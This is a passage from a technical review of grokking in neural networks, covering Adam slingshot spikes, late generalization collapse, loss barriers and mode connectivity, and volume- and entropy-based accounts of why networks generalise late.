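The ordered phase also does not correspond to a generalising region, because the network returned to order several times after epoch 500, each time with a higher test loss than at epoch 114. To show that a drop takes the network to a different region, one would have to compare the weights just before and just after the drop and measure the training loss at points between them.

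The cycles did not appear with plain stochastic gradient descent, small learning rates or small networks. In ten runs on restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, with a learning rate of 0.0005 and 100 numbers in the hidden state, Wei and colleagues counted between 12 and 18 descents per run. In ten runs with a learning rate of 0.0003 and 60 numbers in the hidden state, they counted none. They counted a descent only when the test loss fell by at least 1 in one epoch after 20 epochs of continuous increase. The two sets of runs differ in both learning rate and network size, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

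They attribute the missing cycles to stochastic gradient descent moving the weights too slowly to cross several transitions. In those runs, test loss sometimes jumped to a new level and stayed there, and the Lyapunov exponent changed sign at the same time. This supports the link between test loss and chaos. It does not show whether Adam only moves the network through the transitions faster or causes the sudden drops itself. They accept that the optimiser may play a part.

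### The slingshot mechanism

Adam was already known to cause cycles late in training. It updates each weight w by

w ← w − η m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸. Dividing by √v keeps the steps at a useful size even when the gradients are small. But after a long stretch of tiny gradients, v is tiny, and a sudden increase in the gradient can produce a very large step.

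Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022), in *The Slingshot Mechanism*, trained the usual small transformer on modular division without weight decay. After the model had fitted its training set, training settled into a cycle. The norm of the last layer's weights grew quickly while the training loss stayed low and the internal features hardly changed. Then the training loss spiked, the network got some training examples wrong, the features changed rapidly, and the norm levelled off. After a while the norm began to grow again, producing the staircase pattern that identifies a slingshot.

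The same cycle appeared in image networks, and even in a six-layer linear network trained on 200 photographs. It occurred with Adam, AdamW and RMSProp, but not with stochastic gradient descent or with Adagrad, which does not discount older gradients. Test accuracy often jumped at a slingshot. Raising ε to 10⁻⁵ removed the slingshots from the division task, and the network then failed to generalise within 500,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues concluded that, without explicit regularisation, grokking happens almost only at the start of a slingshot.

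They suspected that the norm grows until the loss surface becomes too steeply curved for the optimiser, which then makes a large jump in the weights. *Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind *Omnigrok*) traced the spikes to the rounding error that Prieto and colleagues had found. Once the right answer's score leads by about 16, its gradient rounds to zero, but the gradients for the wrong answers stay slightly above zero, so they no longer cancel. The remainder pushes the average of the output weights and the average of the features in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow.

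Eventually this growth reduces the lead on some examples to below 16, and their gradients return. In a rough calculation by Liu and colleagues, a typical gradient rises from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam then moves a weight by about 4 × 10⁻⁴. They measured updates of that size at the spike and about 10⁻⁵ before it. When many weights move this far at once, the training loss rises back to the level of random guessing.

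Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic removed the spikes, and so did forcing the gradients to cancel, which supports this account. Liu and colleagues also switched from Adam to plain gradient descent once the training loss had reached zero, using a learning rate of 100,000 to imitate Adam's largest possible steps. A spike still occurred at about the same epoch, but the network never recovered. The size of the step therefore triggers the spike, and the pattern repeats because Adam can adapt afterwards.

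### Whether grokking needs slingshots

Thilak and colleagues had already found that weight decay gave similar generalisation on the division task much sooner and without clear slingshots. Fixing the length of the last layer's weights and inputs had the same effect. But both changes also affect the weights in other ways, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of the spikes.

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, removed the spikes by rewriting the loss formula so that it never adds a tiny number to 1. The new formula is mathematically equivalent but keeps the small gradients accurate. On addition mod 31 with weight decay, all five runs with the new formula generalised faster than those with the standard one. Average test accuracy was 100% with the new formula and 94% with the standard one.

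Without weight decay, a spike can sharply reduce test accuracy. On a² + b² mod 97, the standard and corrected runs improved together until test accuracy reached 61%, at about step 1,250. A spike then cut the standard run's accuracy to 23%, while the corrected run went on to reach 85%.

This seems to contradict the jumps in test accuracy that Thilak and colleagues saw at slingshots, and that Liu and colleagues saw again on modular division. Barron and colleagues attribute the difference to layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. If it comes just before the output layer, enlarging the earlier weights does not change the scores, but each later training step changes the direction of those weights less. A spike that enlarges the weights therefore acts like a cut in the learning rate. This benefit disappears with weight decay or without layer normalisation.

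Liu and colleagues interpret the spikes as perturbations that let training resume in a different part of the loss surface. The weights do leave the low-loss region during a spike, since the training loss rises sharply, but a large enough step can take them out of one part of that region and back into the same part. Slingshots also occur in runs that never generalise.

### Spikes and the learning rate

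A plot that skips epochs can hide these spikes. The forum post *Minor interpretability exploration #1* describes retraining the modular-addition network of Nanda and colleagues with other activation functions. The first plots skipped most epochs. After a reader asked for one dot per epoch, new plots showed very large spikes in the runs with SiLU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

Commenters on the post then discussed the learning rate, which was originally 0.001. At 0.005, the network converged faster and without spikes. In a run with a reduced rate, the reader counted about 120 sharp downward tails in the loss, compared with 14 in another plot. The network still converged at 0.0008 but not at 0.0005. Lowering the rate whenever the training loss rose also reduced the spikes, though large reductions stopped the network from converging.

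If the spikes came simply from steps that were too large, one would expect the opposite. The reader guessed that small steps let the network settle at the bottom of a narrow minimum, where the gradient is almost zero and Adam's rescaling becomes erratic. Rounding in the loss may not be the cause, because the post reused code from Nanda and colleagues, who, according to Barron and colleagues, computed the loss in 64-bit arithmetic. The experiments are informal, but they show that the number of spikes can depend heavily on a setting unrelated to the data.

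### Late collapse

Late collapse adds another turn to the test curve, when performance worsens after the network has generalised. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST for 10 million steps, or two million passes through the training set. They used initial weights eight times the usual size and no weight decay. While training accuracy stayed at 100%, test accuracy began to rise quickly after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about a million, and then fell to about 50%.

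In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) found a similar fall in a one-layer transformer trained on addition mod 113, where average test accuracy went from 97% to 68%. In both cases the network kept much of its ability to generalise, although the paper's abstract describes a fall "back to chance", which would be 10% on the digits and less than 1% on the addition task. Unlike in the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced, the training set stays the same.

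To follow the collapse without test data, Prakash and Martin use a number called α. Each layer's weights form a table, which one can break down into independent directions of different strengths λ. In a table of random numbers the strengths lie within a limited band. Training adds a tail of stronger directions, and α describes how quickly this tail thins out:

number of directions near strength λ ∝ λ^(−α)

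With α = 4, directions twice as strong are 16 times rarer, while with α = 2 they are only four times rarer. A few very strong directions therefore dominate a layer with a low α. According to the theory behind the measure, layers generalise best when α is about 2 and overfit below that.

They also count "correlation traps" by shuffling the entries of the table, which destroys any pattern, and checking whether an unusually strong direction remains. If one does, the layer probably contains a few extremely large weights.

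| Measure | Before generalising | At the peak | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| α on digits, average of two layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| α on addition, average of all layers | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Traps per layer on addition | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Share of the input encoding at three key frequencies, addition | 28% | 89% | 12% |

On the digits, α drops below 2 during the collapse, as the theory predicts. On addition, it rises back to almost its value before generalisation, so α alone is not enough to distinguish a collapsed network from one that has yet to generalise. Prakash and Martin therefore treat the traps as the main signal. But the traps are also an inexact signal, since the 2025 paper's summary of the digit runs lists one trap per layer at peak accuracy, while the 2026 paper lists none.

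A weight decay of 0.01 largely prevented the collapse on the digits. Test accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then stayed close to it. One layer still had two traps at the end and the other had one, compared with averages of 7.5 and 1 without weight decay. A network can evidently have a few traps without losing much accuracy.

The last row of the table, calculated from the published frequencies, concerns the Fourier method that networks use for modular addition. After the collapse, the same three frequencies were still the strongest in the input encoding, but many other frequencies were now present too. Prakash and Martin call the collapse catastrophic forgetting, but their other measurements suggest that the rule was still present. Averaged over all pairs of numbers, the right answer still had the highest score, and the strongest wave in these averaged scores was about seven times as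 large as at the peak. The collapse therefore looks more like interference from other growing weights than a return to the network's earlier memorising solution.

Rounding in softmax cannot explain the fall on the digit task, because that network used squared error and 64-bit arithmetic. But it also trained for millions of steps after fitting its data, using AdamW with no weight decay, which could have produced large, badly directed updates. Repeating the run with smaller steps or plain gradient descent would help show whether such updates caused the fall. *Two Speeds of Learning* also considers the digit task a spurious case of grokking, so the result on addition matters more.

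### Ruling out the optimiser

Comparing the individual curves from several seeds, rather than their average, shows whether a descent is reproducible but not what causes it. Liu and colleagues trained four kinds of image network with five seeds each and saw slingshots in all 20 runs, even though the slingshots were rounding artefacts.

Changing the step size is more informative if one also adjusts the length of the run. If a descent comes from the loss surface and the data, halving the learning rate should double the number of steps before it without changing its shape. In the linear model with two directions, the second fall starts at t = 4.7, which is 470 steps of size 0.01 or 4,700 steps of size 0.001. By the same rule, cycles that begin at epoch 500 with a learning rate of 0.0005 should begin at about epoch 830 with a rate of 0.0003, so a run at the lower rate that stops before then cannot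 show that they are absent. If the number of descents changes with the step size even after this adjustment, as the number of spikes did in the forum experiments, the optimiser is probably involved.

Full-batch training computes each gradient from the whole training set, which removes the noise from choosing examples at random. If a descent still appears, that noise didn't cause it, but it could still be a slingshot, since Thilak and colleagues trained several of their networks on full batches. Full batches can also make slingshots easier to see. When Liu and colleagues trained an image network on batches of 256, only about half the examples had passed the rounding threshold after a million steps. The others kept Adam's running averages from shrinking, so no spike appeared, although the scores still grew abnormally.

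Full-batch runs therefore need a repeat with the loss computed in 64-bit arithmetic, another with a larger ε, and a record of the training loss at every step. A run with plain gradient descent is a weaker check than it seems, because training may never get far enough. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that grokking with cross-entropy, gradient descent and no weight decay would take about 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

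The LSTM cycles appear across several seeds. The rounding error behind slingshots probably does not apply to them in the same form, because it requires separate scores for right and wrong answers and the LSTM has a single output. Adam could still produce sudden jumps as the divisor in its update shrinks. With 35,000 training reviews, one epoch is about 550 steps at a batch size of 64, so the training loss could spike and recover between two recorded points.

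## Paths and barriers between solutions

Two solutions belong to the same region if training loss stays low along some path between them. To test this, researchers compute the loss at points along a path between two trained networks. The simplest path is a straight line.

### Straight lines

If A and B are the weights of two networks of the same design, the points on the line between them are

w(s) = (1 − s)A + sB

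with s running from 0 to 1. At s = 0.5, each weight is the average of its two values. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the value interpolated from its ends:

barrier = max over s of [ L(w(s)) − (1 − s)L(A) − sL(B) ]

Some papers, including *BUMP* (2026), subtract the average of the two end losses instead. *BUMP* uses this version only for networks with nearly equal losses, where the two formulas agree. They disagree when one network memorises and the other generalises. If test loss falls steadily from 15 to 0 along the line, the first formula gives a barrier of zero, while the second gives 7.5 because the loss at the start is 7.5 above the average.

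Two solutions can lie in the same low-loss region even when there is a barrier on the straight line between them. For example, a linear network with two hidden units computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x and should output x. Network A uses only the first unit, with a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other two weights at zero. Network B uses only the second, with a₂ = b₂ = 1 and the other two at zero. Halfway along the line between them, all four weights are 0.5, so the output is 0.5x and the loss is ½(0.5 − 1)² = 0.125. The curve a₁ = b₁ = cos φ, a₂ = b₂ = sin φ also connects A to B, and the loss is zero everywhere on it because the output is always (cos² φ + sin² φ)x = x.

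A and B differ only in the order of their neurons. A hidden layer of 128 units has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ orders, all of which compute the same function, so two separately trained networks will almost never have matching neurons in matching places. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), the loss typically stays low along the straight line between two networks when they share an early part of their training, or when someone has reordered the neurons of one to match the other. *AlphaWiSE* (2026) notes that shared early training does not guarantee a low loss along the line.

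The training data also affect how the loss changes along a path between weights. *What can linear interpolation of neural network loss landscapes tell us?* (2021) measures the loss along the straight line from a network's initial weights to its trained ones. The loss falls all the way when the network is trained on handwritten digits, but rises above its starting value partway along when the same design and optimiser are used on points arranged in spirals.

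### Curved paths

One way to find a curved path is to fix its ends and train its shape. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) uses a cubic Bézier curve,

w(t) = (1 − t)³A + 3(1 − t)²t C₁ + 3(1 − t)t² C₂ + t³B

where C₁ and C₂ are two adjustable points in weight space that bend the curve. Training repeatedly picks a random t, computes the loss there, and moves C₁ and C₂ to lower it. Another method, AutoNEB, places a chain of networks along the straight line, links them as if by springs, and lets each one slide downhill. It adds more networks wherever the loss between neighbours is still high.

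Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, argue that neither approach reliably joins networks trained separately from different random seeds. They report that, because of a bug, the original Bézier code could only join networks that were already close together. In their four attempts with AutoNEB on an image network, the highest training loss along the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, compared with about 2.3 for an untrained network and 0.01 for a trained one.

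Their own method moves one layer at a time a short distance towards the target network. Averaging unrelated weights shrinks them, so the method rescales the layer's weights to their original spread. It then trains the network briefly to bring the loss back down, rescales again, and takes the next step. On ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest training loss along the resulting path was 0.006.

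Finding a low-loss path between two networks is good evidence that they belong to one connected region, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they don't, since a better method might have succeeded.

Even a connected region may be hard to cross. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, used AutoNEB to join image networks and found no loss barriers, but the loss surface curved more steeply around the middle of each path than around its ends. Suppose y is the position along a path, x is the distance from it, and the loss is ½g(y)x². The loss on the path itself is zero everywhere. If noise of strength T keeps jostling x, its average effect on y is the same as that of an extra loss

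(T/2) ln g(y)

(The paper's formula lacks the factor of one half, which does not affect the argument.) If g is 100 times larger in the middle, the weights spend a tenth as much time there as on an equal stretch near the ends. The effects of extra directions multiply, so 100 directions that are each only 10% more curved in the middle reduce the time there to about 1/117.

To check this, Di Carlo and colleagues started networks partway along a path and trained them while forcing every update to stay on it. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, and along one stretch they did so even though the loss rose. This force vanishes without noise, so it should matter little in grokking experiments that train on full batches without dropout.

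### Solutions with different frequencies

Modular addition seems to have clearly separate solutions. Nanda argued in 2022 that the task has a solution for each of the 56 frequencies available when p = 113, and that these solutions lie far apart in weight space. Reordering neurons cannot turn one solution into another, because it changes which neurons carry a wave such as cos(5x) but not the wave's frequency. Nanda considered this a clear disproof, for this task, of the single-basin hypothesis, which holds that all the solutions training finds lie in one basin once their neurons are suitably reordered.

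Unlike reordering neurons, relabelling the numbers can turn frequency 5 into any other frequency. Multiplying every number by a suitable fixed factor modulo 113 does this and preserves addition. But this relabelling is not a symmetry of the training loss, because it shuffles the network's inputs and outputs and moves the training cells to other places in the table.

Trained networks do differ in this way. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), a transformer and a simpler network that both learned modular addition shared none of their five strongest frequencies. Those two networks have different designs, so their weight spaces also differ. *Grokking Can Be Steered* compares networks of one design trained from different seeds on addition mod 31, and finds that their output scores correlate at only 0.45. If every network used the same number of equally strong waves, this correlation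 would equal the fraction of frequencies that two networks share.

A curved path could still join such solutions. Suppose a network gives each candidate answer c the score

r cos(2π·5(a + b − c)/p) + q cos(2π·18(a + b − c)/p)

Both waves reach their maximum at the right answer, so the right answer has the highest score whenever r and q are non-negative and not both zero. A network with spare neurons could build up the second wave and then reduce the first without making any mistakes. If the scores stay large enough, the loss also stays low.

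Tian and colleagues have since found paths of this kind on addition mod 97. They trained pairs of transformers from different random seeds and joined each pair with their layer-by-layer method, training for up to 400 steps after every small move. In ten repetitions, the loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy stayed above 99.85%, which allows at most 14 wrong cells out of 9,409. They do not list the frequencies each network used, but with 48 available, all ten pairs are unlikely to have matched. Nanda's argument therefore counts against straight low-loss paths between reordered networks, but not against a single connected region.

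### What the connected region contains

Tian and colleagues conjecture from these ten repetitions that all weight settings with a loss below 0.0015 form one connected region. They acknowledge that repeated success does not prove this. All the end points come from training, so there could be isolated low-loss regions that training never reaches.

The networks in this experiment were trained on the whole table, and the loss along the path is measured on the whole table too. Every network on the path therefore gets nearly every cell right, and none of them is a memorising solution. A loss below 0.0015 on the full table guarantees a loss below about 0.003 on either half, so the loss along the path would also be low for a training set of half the cells. But the path passes only through the part of the low-loss region for that half where networks also get the other half right.

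A supplementary experiment may join two memorising solutions. It uses two networks trained on only half of the table for x^y mod 97. In the paper's wider tests, networks trained on this task at small moduli tended to memorise without generalising, but the paper gives no test accuracy for these two.

Tian and colleagues use this geometry to explain grokking. The training and test halves of the table each have a low-loss region, and the two regions overlap where a network fits both halves. In a grokking run, the weights first enter the training region outside the overlap and later move into the overlap. In their view, the root cause is misalignment, meaning that much of the training region lies outside the test region. Learning rate, weight decay and initial weights only determine the path the weights take.

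Part of this account is true by definition. If every weight setting that fits the training half also fitted the test half, test loss could not stay high after training loss had fallen. So some misalignment is necessary for any delay, but it exists wherever a network can memorise, including in runs without a delay. The account can explain why one run groks and another does not only with an independent measure of how misaligned the regions are.

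The researchers could not measure the volume of the regions, so they used two indirect probes. Both use x^y modulo 1,997, with x and y below n, so each larger table contains the smaller ones. The researchers expect the low-loss region to shrink as examples are added, but call this a heuristic because the loss is an average, which new examples can lower. For example, if the threshold is 0.0015, weights with an average loss of 0.002 on 100 examples are outside the region, but if those weights fit another 100 examples perfectly, their average loss drops to 0.001 and they are inside it.

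In the first probe, they trained networks with up to 121 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each table size. As n grew from 97 to 1,997, runs that only memorised disappeared, and runs in which training and test accuracy rose together became more common. Delayed generalisation did not occur at any size, though it did at three intermediate sizes when they took the labels modulo 997 instead. In the second probe, they designed each update to lower the training loss and raise the test loss. At n = 97, this easily produced a network with perfect training accuracy and almost no test accuracy. At n = 1,997, both training and test accuracy were close to zero. They accept that the larger table may simply be harder to learn.

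Both trends are consistent with growing alignment, but also with explanations that do not involve regions. A network takes longer to memorise a larger table, so a general rule has more time to develop before memorisation is complete. Memorisation speed could also explain their finding that larger networks are less likely to learn both halves at once, since Song and Ye found that larger models memorise much faster.

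### Keeping mirror pairs together

Since a + b = b + a, every cell off the table's diagonal has a mirror image with the same answer. A random split often puts one cell of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set. Tian and colleagues instead kept every pair on the same side, with 4,705 cells in one half and 4,704 in the other. With ten random seeds and ten different splits of this kind, test accuracy stayed low and test loss never fell. They call this anti-grokking, a term other researchers use for late collapse.

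The network, the optimiser and the number of training cells were the same as in the runs that did generalise. Slingshot spikes still occurred, and a few frequencies were slightly stronger than the rest, though by much less than in a network that has grokked.

But the new split also leaves less information in the training set. The table has 4,753 distinct sums, ignoring order. A random half of the table contains at least one version of about 3,550 of them, while a half made of mirror pairs contains about 2,380. By this measure, which the paper calls coverage, the new training set is equivalent to a random 29% of the table. Tian and colleagues found that their networks failed to generalise fully even when trained on a random 40%.

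They tested this by varying the share of mirror pairs kept together. Generalisation failed when they kept 70% together (65% coverage) and returned at 60% (68% coverage). With random splits of different sizes, it failed at 64% and returned at 70%. The close match suggests that the amount of distinct information explains the failure, similar to the critical dataset size effect in Varma and colleagues' work. It gives no separate evidence about the shape of the regions.

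The split also changes what the test measures. A network that memorised its training cells and learned only that order does not matter would get about half of the test cells right if it trained on a random half of the cells, but almost none if the split kept mirror pairs together.

The required coverage probably depends on the training method. These runs used no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay and their networks generalised with coverage of only about 51%. Adding weight decay to the mirror-pair runs would show whether the failure comes from the split or from the training method.

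A network can generalise late even when no mirror pairs are split between the training and test sets. For one task in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang (2026) kept only one ordering of each sum modulo 67 and trained on 570 of the remaining 2,278 sums. All 16 runs generalised after a delay. Their network adds its encodings of the two numbers, so it treats a + b and b + a identically from the start. They also used a weight decay of 2.

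### Short changes in weight decay

Lin and Wang investigated when, during the long plateau before generalisation, a network's eventual solution becomes fixed. They saved the complete state of a run every 25 epochs, including the optimiser's running averages. From each saved state they started ten copies, changed the weight decay of each by between −0.25 and +0.25 for 500 epochs, then restored the normal value. On its own, the largest increase would shrink a weight by an extra 12% over that period. They compared when each copy and the undisturbed run reached a given test accuracy.

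The main experiments cover 70 undisturbed runs and 239,260 disturbed copies on three tasks:

| Task | Training examples | Normal weight decay | Runs | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether two numbers below 48 are both odd or both even | 304 | 5.0 | 30 | 81,190 |
| Whether three fixed bits out of 50 contain an odd number of 1s | 550 | 1.5 | 24 | 89,750 |
| Addition mod 67, one version of each sum | 570 | 2.0 | 16 | 68,320 |

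Early in the plateau, changing the weight decay had erratic effects, and a small increase could delay generalisation while a larger one hastened it. Later, the more weight decay a copy received, the sooner it generalised. In one run on the first task, the network fitted its training set at epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at epoch 9,625. The ordered pattern appeared at around epoch 5,000 to 5,500, when test accuracy was still at chance. In the runs on this task, the average weight norm stayed within about 4% of its value at fitting throughout the plateau, so a slow decline in the norm does not explain why the effects became ordered.

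They also measured the barrier in test loss between each copy and the undisturbed run. They took the weights from when each network first reached 95% test accuracy and computed test loss at 51 points on the straight line between the two. The barrier was often large when the disturbance came early and shrank towards zero as it came later, but the copies' weight decay still affected how soon they generalised. Late in the plateau, a short change in weight decay therefore mainly affects when the network generalises, and no longer which solution it reaches.

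Later copies share more of their training with the undisturbed run, which by itself makes a low barrier more likely. To address this, Lin and Wang compared disturbances only 500 epochs apart in three runs and followed the copies for several thousand epochs. The earlier disturbances visibly changed the direction of the updates that followed, while the later ones hardly did. This makes it less likely that later copies have low barriers merely because they had less time to diverge, though the comparison uses a two-dimensional projection of the updates rather than the barriers themselves.

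For the first two tasks, they selected runs with a long plateau and a sharp rise. Only 105 of 1,000 runs on the first task and 24 of 508 on the second qualified. They did not select runs on the addition task, which showed the most consistent pattern, but its barriers were low well before the timing effects became ordered. Barrier values are also missing for copies that never reached 95%, and some runs on the first task had many such copies.

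A smaller experiment, on addition mod 97, replaced weight decay with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights. The test-loss barrier was close to zero during most of the plateau, but the training-loss barrier fell only late. The two can differ because a network with 95% test accuracy still has some test loss. For example, if both ends of the path have a test loss of 0.2 and a training loss of zero, and both losses are 0.1 halfway along it, the test-loss barrier is zero and the training-loss barrier is 0.1. The barriers in the three main tasks therefore do not directly show whether two solutions lie in the same region of low training loss.

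These results fit the theory that weight decay makes the weights drift slowly along the zero-loss set. However, the study measures barriers only between generalising networks. A barrier of zero shows that two runs from the same memorising state end in the same low-loss region, but not whether they crossed a barrier to get there.

### From a memorising solution to a generalising one

No published study appears to have measured the training-loss barrier between a memorising network and the generalising network it becomes later in the same run, but several papers describe the change as an escape. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) summarises it as "confinement, barrier growth, escape", based on how strongly the loss surface curves at right angles to the training path. Strong curvature in those directions makes a valley narrow but does not block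 movement along it.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* conjectures that weight decay above a critical strength makes the memorising basin unstable. In its experiments, nearly all runs with a weight decay of at least 1.0 generalised after a delay, compared with fewer than 60% at 0.1. Such a threshold can exist without a barrier in the training loss. In the model of Gning and Dohmatob, weight decay also determines which solution is stable, because it changes the total objective that training minimises.

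Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) come closest to the missing measurement in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*. They trained a transformer on addition mod 97 and, at many points in the run, plotted the loss along a line from the current weights towards the final ones. With 30% of the addition table used for training, the plots showed two low points in training loss, only one of which also had low test loss. They concluded that the network stays near the other low point while it memorises, and generalises when it leaves.

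The plots do not establish this. A hump on a straight line can disappear on a curved path, as in the network with two hidden units. Notsawo and colleagues also rescaled the direction separately for each group of weights, so the line might not pass through the final weights. They give no value for the barrier and saw no obstacles in random directions. They also urge caution in interpreting such drastically simplified pictures.

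A training run is a path from the memorising network to the generalising one, so the highest training loss along it is an upper limit on the barrier. In the ordinary grokking run of Tian and colleagues, training loss was about 0.002 soon after training accuracy reached 100% and had fallen to about 0.0002 by the time test accuracy approached 99%. This suggests that loss falls along the path, except at the slingshot spikes in the same curve, when the weights may have briefly left the low-loss region. Whether the path stays in that region also depends on the loss threshold used to define it. At 0.0015, the value in their conjecture, the network was still just outside the region when it first fitted its training set.

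Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tunneling the Loss Landscape*, cite earlier work in which training loss fell steadily between memorising and generalising, and conclude that no large energy barrier lies between the two. They attribute the delay in generalising to the weights moving slowly. In a small transformer learning x² + y mod 67, the distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 at the start to about 0.01 by epoch 100, and to about 0.0001 by the end of training. They also added tiny amounts of noise to copies of the network. Copies made at the start drifted apart, while copies made after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time.

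Randomly swapping 1% of the weights within each layer during the plateau made these networks generalise much sooner. Chan and colleagues rejected a swap only if it led to a very large loss, so a swap could move the weights out of the low-loss region. The speed-up is equally consistent with a barrier blocking the usual route and with an open route along which the weights were barely moving.

A direct test for a barrier needs only two saved states from one run, one from after memorisation and one from after generalisation, and the training loss at a few dozen points on the line between them. If there is a barrier on the line, the path the run took can be the starting point for a search for a path with a lower barrier.

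## Volume, sharpness and pictures of the training path

A low-loss path between two solutions shows that they belong to one region, but not how wide that region is around each. A solution is flat if moderate changes to its weights barely raise the training loss, and sharp if small changes raise it a lot. According to an old idea, flat solutions generalise better, and training tends to find them because they take up more of the weight space. *How to explain grokking* (2024) applies this idea to the delay in grokking. In its account, as in Millidge's essay, gradient noise moves the weights at random along the zero-loss set, but here it carries them from a narrow region of memorising solutions to a wide region of generalising ones.

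A random walk needs about N² steps to get as far as N steps in a straight line. If a network moves straight to a memorising solution in 1,000 steps, then walks randomly over the same distance to a generalising one, generalising should take about a million steps, as it did in the division run of Power and colleagues. The match may be a coincidence, because the delay varies with weight decay and the amount of training data. The delay also occurs in full-batch training, where there is no sampling noise to drive a random walk.

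### The volume around one solution

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, measured the room around trained networks. They moved the weights in a random direction until the training loss passed a threshold, recorded the distance r, and repeated this for 500 directions. For a network with n weights, the estimated volume is

V = (volume of the unit ball) × (average of rⁿ)

The largest distance dominates the average because the distances are raised to such a high power. With 100,000 weights, a direction in which the network can move 1% further counts about 10⁴³² times as much. The method can therefore rank solutions only if their volumes differ enormously, as they usually did in these experiments. It also covers only the points that a straight line from the solution can reach without crossing the threshold. The full volume is often infinite, since in many networks doubling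 the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doesn't change the output.

On images of handwritten digits, the flattest solutions generalised worse than some sharper ones. Fan and colleagues computed the training loss on only 60 digits and compared networks trained on those 60 with networks trained on all 60,000. The networks trained on 60 digits had far larger volumes but much lower test accuracy, 67.5% against 97.7%. Adding wrongly labelled images to the training set also led to solutions with small volumes, but those generalised badly, so sharpness alone does not make a solution generalise well.

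They then followed a network with one hidden layer as it learned arithmetic mod 97 from about a third of the table. Between epochs 500 and 5,000, the training loss hardly changed, while test accuracy rose sharply and the volume became much smaller. The volume was already shrinking steadily before test accuracy began to rise. Training a digit-recognition network for longer barely changed its volume.

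This is the opposite of moving from a ravine to a valley. The steady decline also counts against a random search that eventually finds a better region by chance, and it fits the gradual growth of the generalising circuit that Nanda and colleagues measured.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the final network generalises because it is simple, although it is sharp. Flat solutions might be expected to generalise because their weights can be rounded coarsely without harm, which makes them easy to describe. But a network can also have a short description because its weights follow a pattern, even if each weight has to be precise. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) measured how far networks can be compressed when some loss of accuracy is allowed. By this measure, complexity rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. Networks without regularisation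 stayed complex and only memorised.

### Counting all solutions at a given loss

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, did not measure the surroundings of a particular network. They estimated the total volume V of all weight settings that have a given training loss L and test accuracy A, and took its logarithm, which physicists call the entropy:

S(L, A) = ln V(L, A)

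Picking weights at random would almost never produce a low training loss. The researchers therefore used a simulation that moves the weights like particles and keeps a running estimate of S. The simulation pushes the weights away from combinations of loss and accuracy that it has visited often. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the running estimate gives their relative volumes. For addition mod 67, this took 60 million epochs and roughly 6,000 GPU hours.

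They trained and sampled a one-layer transformer on half of the table for each of three formulas, all mod 67. For x + y and x² + y, the most common networks at low training loss generalised, and entropy did not dip between the memorising and generalising networks. For x³ + xy² + y, which the transformer could not learn, the most common networks did not generalise either, though some reached about 20% test accuracy (chance is 1.5%). The method therefore does not automatically favour generalising networks.

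Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network has no barrier to cross in either training loss or entropy. They compare memorisation to how glass forms. A liquid that cools too quickly solidifies in a disordered arrangement, then settles very slowly into a more stable one. Similarly, the optimiser lowers the training loss so fast that the network ends up in a rare, memorising state, where the gradients are too small to move it out quickly.

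Two further experiments support this comparison. In the first, with the weight norm held at 30, the delay mostly disappeared and ordinary training stayed close to the most common networks at each loss. The second used a purpose-built optimiser that seeks high-entropy states using only the training loss. The network then generalised after about 2,000 steps with little delay, and its weight norm grew to about 175, so generalising did not require small weights. The optimiser is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near generalisation.

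Weight space could contain a barrier even though this map shows none, because each point on the map represents all networks with the same training loss and test accuracy. For example, the low-loss region could have two separate pieces, one containing networks with 0–60% test accuracy and the other containing networks with 40–100%. The map would then have no gap, but no low-loss path would lead from 0% to 100%.

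The result also depends on the limits set on the size of the weights. Zhang and colleagues needed these limits to keep the volume finite, and in a space with so many dimensions nearly all the volume lies close to them. In a ball with 200,000 dimensions, for example, the points within 99% of the radius from the centre make up about 10⁻⁸⁷³ of the volume. The map may therefore mostly describe networks with larger weights than training with weight decay produces. The fixed-norm experiment avoids this problem, and the most common networks at low loss generalised there too.

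*Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) takes the opposite view, that noise must carry the network out of a state that is stable against small disturbances. Its evidence comes from a linear network that cannot memorise its training sample. Training error stays flat until the network escapes, so this is not delayed generalisation in the sense used here. The paper suggests that "grokking" may cover several phenomena.

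### Small surroundings and a large total

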